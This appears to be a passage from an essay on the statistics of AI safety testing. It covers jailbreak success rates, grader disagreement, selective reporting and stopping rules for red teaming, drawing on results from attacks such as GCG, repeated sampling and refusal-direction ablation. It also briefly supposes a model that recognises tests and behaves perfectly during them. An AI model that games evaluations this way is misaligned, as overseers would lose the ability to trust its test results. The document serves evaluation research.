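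The amount of elicitation a test needs depends on which potential attackers the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks whether developers justify their elicitation by comparing it with what potential attackers could manage. It gave one framework half marks because the framework listed suitable techniques but did not show that they were comprehensive enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

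Selective reporting can make a model look less capable than it is. If a developer tests a model with three sets of tools and it scores 12%, 19% and 31%, the highest score is the most informative because it shows that the model can do at least about that well. Publishing only the 12% hides the evidence that better tools raise the score.

A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a jailbreak could get it to do so. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis published by the research group FAR.AI, therefore recommends that companies publish dangerous-capability results from both before and after they add safety measures. It notes that Anthropic has tested "low-refusal" versions of its models to get the "before" results.

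### Temperature, seeds and repeated attempts

A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The temperature controls the amount of randomness, and the seed fixes the particular random choices. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. A separate model graded every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model tested, received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

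When only the seed changed, an average of 7.8% of prompts received more than one label at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. Labels varied at temperature zero partly because the hardware's arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable and partly because the grader was inconsistent. For one model, 81 prompts changed labels at temperature zero, and the grader gave different labels to identical responses for at least nine of them. Zhou and colleagues repeated their original prompts five times at temperature zero on two models and found no new harmful answers among 370 requests, but they counted only safe answers that became harmful, not every change of label.

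Many testers use temperature zero because it makes results easier to repeat. Beyer and colleagues object that chatbots usually run at higher temperatures. A model that refuses at temperature zero may give harmful answers a substantial share of the time in real use, so the test overstates the model's safety.

The effect of temperature depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. Chouldechova and colleagues include this point in a general argument about when two attack success rates can be compared. The rates must estimate probabilities that it makes sense to compare, and each estimate must be accurate. Defining such a probability requires specifying a population of requests, a criterion for success, and what the attacker may do, including the number of attempts.

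Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper that compared GCG with a new method called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. On Llama 2 13B, the paper reported that the new method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG was judged on one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during its search.

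They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, taking 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

These results are compatible because different patterns of success can produce the same average. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The share of requests that succeed at least once is then 20%, whether each is tried once or 49 times. If instead every request succeeds one time in five, the share is still 20% after one attempt but nearly 100% after 49. Raising the temperature moved the models partway from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others that had almost never succeeded began to do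 so occasionally.

Repeated sampling can therefore appear as effective as a sophisticated attack. In a third experiment, the researchers sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one response graded as harmful. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new jailbreak should at least outperform sending the same plain request 50 times.

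### Graders and cutoffs

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on the grading model to determine what counted as harm.

To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave the same outputs to eight graders used in those papers. They ran two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench requests. Refusal-direction ablation alters a model's internal activity to suppress refusals. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 GCG responses by hand, using criteria written after a pilot and fixed before this labelling began.

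| Grader of the GCG responses | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
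| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Measured attack success rates for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation made it look less than half as vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, 32 of them apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. After correction for multiple tests, only OpenAI Moderation showed a statistically significant difference between the models, so choosing a grader by significance would have meant choosing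 the one that agreed least with the human labels.

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of harm. In one example, a model asked for fake news produced an obviously absurd headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which roughly met the request but was unlikely to deceive anyone. The human criteria counted compliance with a request about weapons or hacking as a success even if the instructions wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. Another annotator might use different criteria, and Wan and colleagues present their labels as one reference point.

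The cutoff can matter as much as the grader. When GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. On the 0–10 scale, the cutoff made little difference because GPT-4o gave scores near one end or the other. Partial answers create a similar problem. In Larsen's results, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied 5.9% of the time and partly complied another 10.9%, so its failure rate is either 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial compliance counts as failure.

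A large enough difference remains under all of these choices. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, refusal-direction ablation had a higher success rate than GCG under every grader, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

Even with the same grading model, results can depend on the instructions it is given. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses from six models under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from requests about copyright. On chemical and biological requests, the range was 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was the most accurate.

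Graders can also do worse on attacks than on the ordinary responses that developers use to check them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several graders with 6,642 human labels and found that the graders' accuracy was often close to chance. The humans labelled only responses that another automatic grader had called harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Accuracy on all responses would probably be higher. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a grader missed.

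Grading errors especially distort the results of attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attacker who generates 392 responses will probably be credited with a success even if none of them is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes many small random changes to a request and keeps the most harmful-looking result.

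Researchers can choose a grader for good reasons and still change the result considerably. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, compared two candidate graders on 190 responses. GPT-4o classified 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 classified 4.7%. The paper reported both figures and used GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the models under test. It called this choice more conservative because GPT-5.2 counted fewer successful attacks. Anthropic has used "conservative" in the opposite sense, for grading that counted more failures by the model.

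The last choice is which results to leave out. Zhang excluded 4.6% of verdicts because a program couldn't read them, and checked that treating them differently did not change the main conclusions. This check is worth making because exclusions can change the failure rate. If a test of 200 prompts produces ten failures and nine unreadable verdicts, excluding those nine gives a failure rate of 5.2%, but the true rate is 9.5% if all nine were also failures.

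### The lowest of ten samples

Suppose that a system fails on 5% of prompts. A tester draws ten independent samples of 200 prompts, runs each once, and reports the lowest failure rate. Each measured rate has a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54%.

The lowest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The standard error here also happens to be 1.54 percentage points, so the reported rate will average about 5% − 1.54 × 1.54%, or 2.6%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of failures gives 2.8%. If the tester's limit is 3%, or six failures in 200, a single sample has a 12% chance of passing, and the lowest of ten has a 73% chance.

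The drop is usually smaller if the tester keeps the same 200 prompts and changes only the seed. With new prompts, the rate varies partly because some samples happen to contain more of the prompts that the system fails on. With fixed prompts, that source of variation disappears. If p is the average failure rate on n prompts, and V is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to another, the variance of the measured rate falls from p(1 − p)/n to

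(p(1 − p) − V)/n.

For example, if eight of the 200 prompts always fail, four fail half the time and the other 188 never fail, the average rate is still 5%, but the lowest rate from ten seeds will average 4.3% and can never be below 4%. If the model and grader are fully repeatable at temperature zero, changing the seed does nothing. At the other extreme, if every prompt has the same 5% chance of failing, V is zero and choosing the luckiest seed is as effective as choosing the luckiest sample of prompts. Higher temperatures tend to make this kind of selection more effective because more prompts have uncertain outcomes. Running more seeds won't reveal whether a fixed set of prompts is itself a lucky one.

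A larger test reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a lenient setting. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, the lowest of ten samples of 10,000 prompts each would average about 4.7%. A grader whose instructions cause it to miss half of the harmful answers would still report about 2.5%.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to fix one configuration before seeing any results. This prevents the tester from picking the lowest rate, but the tester may still choose a poor configuration, or one that earlier models did well on. Committing before the model exists only partly helps with the second problem, because successive models from one developer tend to be similar.

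A tester who needs to experiment with settings can do so on one set of prompts and report results on another. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark come with a small development set for this purpose, with the full set kept for headline claims. Testing on new prompts removes the luck in the first score, just as it does when a tester has picked the best of several model variants. This requires extra prompts, and the tester must not change the settings after seeing the second result. It also doesn't correct for a lenient grader, which will be just as lenient on the new prompts.

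Reporting every configuration shows readers how much the choices matter, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five wordings, two system prompts, four temperatures and five seeds make 200 configurations, or 74,000 responses for a set of 370 prompts. Adding graders takes relatively little computation because they can score stored responses. Attacks can take much more, as GCG's default settings require 256,000 runs of the model for each request. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that demanding larger tests could exclude academic researchers with little computing power.

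A tester who can't run the full grid can vary one setting at a time around a main configuration, but may miss combinations that are worse than any single change. Zhang suggests publishing the range of rates across several versions of the grader's instructions. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes a defence against attacks spread over several messages, reported results from several graders after finding that the graders agreed only moderately. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) found that reports of model evaluations often omitted even the prompting method or the metric.

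Validating a grader means comparing it with human labels and measuring two error rates. Let t be the share of harmful responses that it catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is a, the measured rate will average

t × a + f × (1 − a).

When failures are rare, most of the failures a grader reports can be false alarms. If 1% of responses are real failures (a), and the grader flags 90% of those (t) and 2% of harmless responses (f), the measured failure rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged responses are harmless. A tester who knows t and f can calculate a as (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

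The correction works only if t and f are right for the system under test. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of 48 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 992 harmless responses. Correcting each model's score with these combined error rates gives attack success rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% under the human labels. The classifier was much worse at catching Llama 3's harmful answers, so the correction did not remove the false difference between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each system and attack when the rates differ.

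Beyer and colleagues suggest checking at least 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This will reveal a grader that raises many false alarms. But if the system fails 5% of the time, 100 random responses will contain only about five failures, too few to measure how often the grader misses one. The tester can label extra responses that the grader flagged, or on which several graders disagree, and weight the results to account for the uneven sampling. Labelling only the flagged responses, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, lets the tester correct for false alarms but not for missed failures.

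### Averages and worst cases

An average over configurations is a good summary when the configurations represent ordinary use. If 80% of users see the model with a system prompt and 20% without one, a developer can weight the two failure rates by those shares to estimate the overall failure rate in ordinary use. An unweighted average over whatever settings the tester happened to try does not estimate that rate.

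When someone is trying to cause harm, the worst case is more relevant, because an attacker can choose the wording and try again after a refusal. The highest rate for any single configuration may still understate the risk. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of Zhou and colleagues' five wordings got harmful answers to 14.9% of requests, but an attacker who tried all five would get a harmful answer from at least one of them for 27.8% of requests.

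Choosing the highest failure rate can also exaggerate the risk, because that rate may be high partly by chance. If the ten samples of 200 prompts all come from a system that fails 5% of the time, the highest rate will average 7.5%. To correct for this, a tester can identify the worst configuration on one set of prompts and measure it again on another, as with the best configuration.

When graders disagree, neither the highest rate nor the average is a good summary. An attacker can choose the prompt but not the definition of harm, and averaging a strict definition with a lenient one gives a rate that matches neither. The tester should choose the definition that fits the claim, check the grader against it, and use the other graders to show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

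Even a request that seldom succeeds will probably succeed at least once given enough independent attempts, so the worst case depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed. A plot of the success rate against the number of attempts lets readers choose the limit that fits the attacker they have in mind.

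## Deciding when to stop red teaming

A red team that has found nothing after 300 attempts can stop or make 300 more. If it has found three failures, it can report them, or it can fix the model and start again. These decisions can change the false-pass probability even when the team chose its prompts, settings and grader in advance. Statisticians call it optional stopping when the decision to continue testing depends on the results so far.

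### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to fix the number of attempts and make all of them regardless of the results. The probability of finding no failure in an unsafe system is then (1 − p)^n, as in the baseline case.

Many red teams stop when a budget runs out, and published results often report the hours or money spent. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Security* (2026), Anthropic announced in January that 1,700 hours of red teaming had found no universal jailbreak for a new system. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each of four models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold between models.

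A budget is as good a stopping rule as a fixed number of attempts if nobody extends or cuts it because of the results. A figure such as 1,700 hours does not show whether anyone did, because the team may have planned 1,700 hours from the start or planned 1,000 and continued after finding something to fix.

A third rule is to stop at the first failure. This cannot produce a false pass, because the test ends with a failure on record, but it gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. If a system fails on 1% of attempts, and testers stop at the first failure and divide one by the number of attempts, their estimates will average 4.7%, because a few very early failures give very high rates. Testers can remove the bias by continuing until the fifth failure and dividing four by one less than the number of attempts.

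Testers who stop at the first failure also need a limit in case none appears. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of the model's biological safeguards, with testing from 28 April to 27 July. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) analyses this kind of search by measuring the time to first jailbreak within a budget of attack strategies and conversation turns. It uses survival analysis, a method from medicine that accounts for patients who are still alive when a study ends. If a run exhausts its budget without a jailbreak, the time to first jailbreak is recorded as at least the length of the run.

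The stopping rule most favourable to a developer is to continue testing until the system produces a set number of clean attempts in a row. Any system that sometimes behaves well will eventually do this. A system that fails on 1% of attempts needs 173 attempts on average to produce 100 clean ones in a row, and has a nearly 99% chance of doing so within 500.

### Dropping the failed rounds

Suppose that a team tests this system in separate batches of 100. A single batch is clean with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37. If the team runs up to five batches, stops at the first clean one and reports only that, the probability of a clean report is

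1 − (1 − 0.37)^5 = 0.90.

A reader who sees no failures in 100 attempts would put the failure rate below about 3%, a bound that should be wrong at most 5% of the time. But if a system that fails on 3% of attempts is tested in five batches of 100, there is a 22% chance that at least one batch will have no failures.

Dropping the earlier batches distorts the results much more than stopping early does. If the team stops at the first clean batch but pools and reports every attempt, the published failure rate for the 1% system averages 0.68%, which is too low. However, the report contains no failures only when the first batch was clean, which happens 37% of the time. If the team drops the earlier batches, the report contains no failures 90% of the time.

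Engineers met the same problem when testing the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a test in which the software had to handle about 4,600 simulated emergencies without an error, enough for 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand emergencies. They point out that if anyone repeated the test often enough, the software would eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate and even if nobody fixed a fault.

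One proposal for software that had failed and been repaired was to treat it as new and require the same test again. This ignores the successes before the failure, which is cautious, but it also ignores the failure itself, which is a reason to doubt the software and perhaps the people who wrote it. Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian rule counts everything since testing began. The software needs 4,602 emergencies in total if it has never failed, 6,635 if it has failed once and 8,402 if it has failed twice. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version must therefore handle another 5,635 without error, about a thousand more than the original test required. The second test is shorter than the first only if the failure comes after the 2,033rd emergency.

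That rule assumes that a repair won't introduce a serious new fault. The assumption is harder to accept for language models, because retraining one can change its behaviour on requests unrelated to the original failure. On the other hand, a successful repair can lower the failure rate so much that the old results are a poor guide to the new model. In *ARES* (2026), which describes a method for finding and repairing weaknesses, a first round of red teaming found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5%, and a second round on the repaired model found them at 4.3%.

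The second ARES round tested a different model, so it was not a case of retesting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better result by chance. A developer that repairs a model between rounds can fairly base its claim on the last round if it reports the earlier rounds and what changed. But if the last round reuses the prompts that guided the repair, a clean result may show only that the model has learned those prompts.

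### Looking at the results as they come in

A team that reports every attempt can still mislead readers by checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look good. In work on clinical trials, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that a researcher who tests accumulating data 50 times at the 5% level has a 32% chance of getting at least one significant result when there is no real effect. The table gives further figures from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), along with the stricter level that each test must meet to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

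| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false "significant" result | Level per look that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | |
| 1,000 | 53% | |

With unlimited looks, the chance of a false positive rises to 100%. These figures assume equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, but Pocock says the results are broadly similar for other data and other patterns of looking. Of 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, 33 had analysed their results during the trial, and most had no agreed rule for stopping.

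Checking an AI system's results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant produces false alarms when the tester is checking whether the system is worse than an acceptable rate, and false passes when the tester is checking whether it is better than an unacceptable rate.

An ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls below 1% after 299 attempts with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If a system fails on exactly 1% of attempts, a tester who fixes the number of attempts in advance at any one of these totals has about a 5% chance of getting a bound below 1%. A tester who watches the bound and stops as soon as it falls below 1% has about an 11% chance of getting one within 773 attempts, and continuing past 773 raises the chance further.

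Checking the results after every attempt gives a system no extra chances to pass if passing requires no failures since the first attempt. A system with no failures after 299 attempts must also have had none after 298. Repeated checking inflates the chance of passing when the tester will accept some failures or restart the count after one. Some statisticians go further and hold that the reason for stopping should never affect how anyone interprets the data, a view that follows from the likelihood principle.

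### How much clean testing is enough

The rule of three says which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. Kaur asks a related question: by how much should a clean result change someone's mind? The answer requires two rates to compare, an unacceptable one, p_u, and an acceptable one, p_s. The probability of n clean attempts at the first rate, divided by the probability at the second, is the likelihood ratio

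[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this number gives the odds after the test. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u. If p_u is 1% and p_s is 0.5%, each clean attempt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so one attempt barely changes them, but the effect compounds over many attempts.

| Standard, for an unacceptable rate of 1% | Clean prompts needed |
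|---|---|
| Odds of being unsafe fall by half | 138 |
| False-pass probability below 5% | 299 |
| Odds of being unsafe fall tenfold | 458 |
| Odds of being unsafe fall a hundredfold | 915 |

The 299 does not depend on the acceptable rate, but the other numbers do. If an acceptable system fails on 0.1% of prompts instead of 0.5%, a tenfold reduction takes 255 clean prompts, because the two hypotheses are easier to tell apart.

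Kaur bases the standard on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator should then approve release only after those odds have fallen a hundredfold. The number of clean prompts required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the unacceptable rate of harm, from 915 at a rate of 1% to 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

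At some point nobody can afford the test. If N is the largest feasible number of prompts, the smallest unacceptable rate for which a clean result can halve the odds is roughly

0.69 / (0.5 × N).

Kaur takes N to be 100,000, which gives a limit of 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000 attempts. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit depends on the assumption about cost, and a developer who could run and grade ten million prompts would lower it a hundredfold. The grader also matters, because a stricter definition of failure raises the rate being tested and may bring it above the limit.

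Improving the attack can provide more evidence than adding prompts. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine (0.9/0.1). If the unacceptable failure rate were 0.1%, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much.

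But if a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe systems alike, its failure leaves the odds unchanged, because the ratio is 0.1/0.1. Even if it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns together provide slightly less evidence than one failed campaign of the more selective kind. To interpret a red team's failure to break a model, readers therefore need to know both its record of breaking other models and how often it "breaks" acceptable ones, for instance because its grader flags harmless answers.

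These calculations all assume that attempts are independent and have the same probability of failure, so near-copies of one prompt, or successive probes in one campaign, can't each count as a full attempt. If the model can recognise tests, there is also a limit to what more attempts can show. If there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model has recognised the test and will behave perfectly throughout, no number of clean attempts can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten.

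### Valid ways to stop early

Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids the problem of repeated looks at the results but can waste effort. If a system fails the first five of 300 planned attempts, few testers would want to make the rest. Stopping early for a failure doesn't make false passes more likely, though it makes a good system somewhat more likely to be rejected. Stopping early for a pass requires a stricter standard, and statisticians have developed several.

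Group-sequential designs allow a set number of looks at the data and use a stricter significance level at each look than a single test would. Pocock's version uses the same level every time, as in the right-hand column of the table of looks. He illustrates it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed five times. At the last analysis, the p-value for the difference in response was below 0.05 but did not reach the required 0.0158. Pocock therefore called the result interesting but inconclusive.

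A red team testing against a failure rate of 1% at a level of 0.0158 can stop after 413 attempts without a failure, compared with 299 for a single look. Pocock's levels are approximate for events this rare, but a tester can compute exact ones. The plan has to state the number of looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that McPherson was already asking for trial protocols to state the number and timing of looks.

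*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares Pocock's boundary with O'Brien and Fleming's, which is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five looks, the required significance level goes from about 0.0005% at the first to 4.1% at the last. Early passes are very rare, but a team that reaches the last look loses little by having looked earlier. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the design. This boundary suits a safety test better than Pocock's if a premature pass would do serious harm and extra attempts are easy to run.

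Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which factories used for quality control during the Second World War, lets the tester check the results after every attempt. The tester chooses two failure rates, say 1% and 0.2%, and tracks the ratio of the results' probability at 0.2% to their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each attempt without a failure multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Testing ends with a pass if the ratio climbs to an upper limit and with a fail if it drops to a lower one.

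Wald's formulas calculate the limits from the permitted error rates. If the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing the 1% system and a 10% chance of failing the 0.2% system, the limits are 18 and about 0.105. A system then passes if it has no failures in 360 attempts, and fails if it has a second failure within the first 122. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the method was never widely adopted in clinical trials because a test might run forever when the true value is between the two hypotheses. If attempts are independent, the test does end eventually, but nobody can say in advance when, which is awkward for a team with a release date.

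### Betting against an unsafe system

E-values generalise Wald's idea. An e-value is a non-negative number that would average at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested were true. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2020) explains it as a bet in which a $1 ticket pays out the e-value in dollars. If the hypothesis is true, buyers should not expect to make money, so a $20 payout is evidence against it.

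For a safety test, the hypothesis is that the system fails on at least 1% of attempts, and the tester bets that the true rate is 0.2%. The stake grows and shrinks by the same factors as Wald's ratio. The bet is fair at a failure rate of exactly 1%, since the average factor is

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.

At higher failure rates the tester loses money on average. The chance that the stake *ever* reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) places at the centre of the theory. If the tester passes the system when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the false-pass probability is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results and whatever makes them stop.

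It takes 373 clean attempts for the stake to grow by a factor of 20. One failure cuts the stake to a fifth, and recovering from that takes about 200 more clean attempts. If there are no failures, a test that can be stopped at any time therefore needs 74 more attempts than the 299 of a fixed test, but it can continue after a failure.

The tester has to choose the bet before seeing the results, and the choice matters:

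| Failure rate the tester bets on | Clean attempts to reach 20 | Extra clean attempts after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | No recovery possible |
| 0.1% | 332 | About 254 |
| 0.2% | 373 | About 200 |
| 0.5% | 595 | About 138 |

Betting that the system never fails reproduces the fixed test. It is the fastest bet if there are no failures, but a single failure permanently reduces the stake to zero. Betting on a failure rate of 0.2% works well if the true rate is near that. The stake then takes about 620 attempts on average to reach 20, because a few failures are expected. But if the true rate is 0.5%, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, and the test may never reach a verdict even though the system fails half as often as the limit allows. A tester who is unsure can divide the initial stake among several bets and add up the winnings.

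E-values from successive tests can be multiplied, even if the first result prompted the second test. If one red team gets an e-value of 4 and the developer then hires another, which gets 5 on new attempts, the combined e-value is 20. Grünwald and colleagues call this optional continuation, which ordinary p-values do not allow.

E-values protect against repeated looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation of a two-group study with 100 looks, in which an unadjusted 5% test produced false positives in 37.6% of studies and an e-value did so in 2.2%. The e-value's rate was well below the permitted 5%, so the method was stricter than necessary, which usually means it requires more data.

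E-values don't protect against dropped results. A system that fails on 1% of attempts has a 0.024 probability of getting through 373 attempts in a row without a failure from a given starting point. If the team resets the stake to 1 after each failure and reports only the last run, the probability of getting such a run within ten starts is 0.21.

### When the red team adapts

The betting argument allows attempts to depend on each other. It requires that, if the hypothesis is true, every attempt has at least a 1% chance of success given everything that happened before. For prompts drawn at random from a fixed population, this means that the system fails on at least 1% of that population.

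Red-teamers who adapt their attempts are not sampling from a fixed population, so the calculation is still valid but supports a weaker conclusion. Reaching 20 is evidence only that at least some of this team's attempts had less than a 1% chance of success. A team that sent the same blocked request 373 times would also reach 20, but would learn nothing about other requests.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, deal with this by testing two hypotheses at once. The first is that the system has no weak spot, defined as a sufficiently common type of input on which its performance falls below a threshold. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak spot. Evidence against the first hypothesis shows that the system has a flaw, while evidence against the second shows only that it has passed this particular audit. Together,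 the two results amount to a verdict on the system itself only if the budget is large and the auditor can home in on a weak spot whenever one exists.

The paper also proves that an auditor can announce a flaw at any time, but that a valid procedure with a 5% error limit has at most a 5% chance of announcing a pass before the planned budget is used up, even for a system that deserves to pass. The next attack the auditor thinks of might succeed, and earlier failed attacks do not rule that out. Wald's test and e-values therefore allow early passes for a fixed stream of prompts, but not for an attacker who may still be learning.

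Zhou, Vossler and colleagues simulated audits using science questions. An auditor that already knew where the weak spot was needed only 15 to 25 observations to establish it, while auditors with rigid sampling plans often missed it and passed the system. The researchers also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that adapted to earlier results concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. The auditors were all programs, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human red teams.

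Developers who fix each failure as they find it may care more about failures they have not yet seen than about the overall failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stopping rule for this case. The rule bounds the probability that the next session will contain a new type of failure, and testing stops when the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

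New types usually turn up often at the start, which would ruin a bet placed on the first day. Li and colleagues therefore divide the stake among bets that begin at different times, so that some of it is left when new types become rare. Starting over in this way is legitimate because the tester sets aside the stake for each later bet before seeing any results.

They tried the rule on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. With the threshold at 10%, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. Even after that much testing, up to one session in ten could still reveal a new type of failure. Having a language model do most of the grading reduced the number of checked labels from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943 to allow for the model's mistakes.

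*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses simulated data to compare how soon several betting methods can stop. Neither that comparison nor the coding-agent experiment describes how a developer ended a real red-teaming exercise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers would work with private data and might define a new failure differently.

Their guarantee also requires sessions drawn at random from the system's expected use, or from a different mixture whose relation to expected use is known. A developer who deliberately oversamples risky tasks can correct for it by weighting, but no one can supply the weights for a jailbreak that hasn't been invented yet. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be hopeless if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions would carry no information about future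 ones. The rule also treats all new types of failure alike, so a 10% bound does not distinguish a deleted file from a catastrophe.

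## Does the stopping rule matter if every result is reported?

A red team sends a system 700 prompts, drawn at random from a fixed population, and publishes every result. The system fails on three of them, including the last. Statisticians disagree about whether a reader also needs to know why the team stopped there. Error statisticians, who judge a result by how often the method behind it would mislead, say the reader does. Many Bayesians, who ask how far the result should shift a reader's beliefs, say the reason for stopping is irrelevant once the record is complete.

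### One record, two p-values

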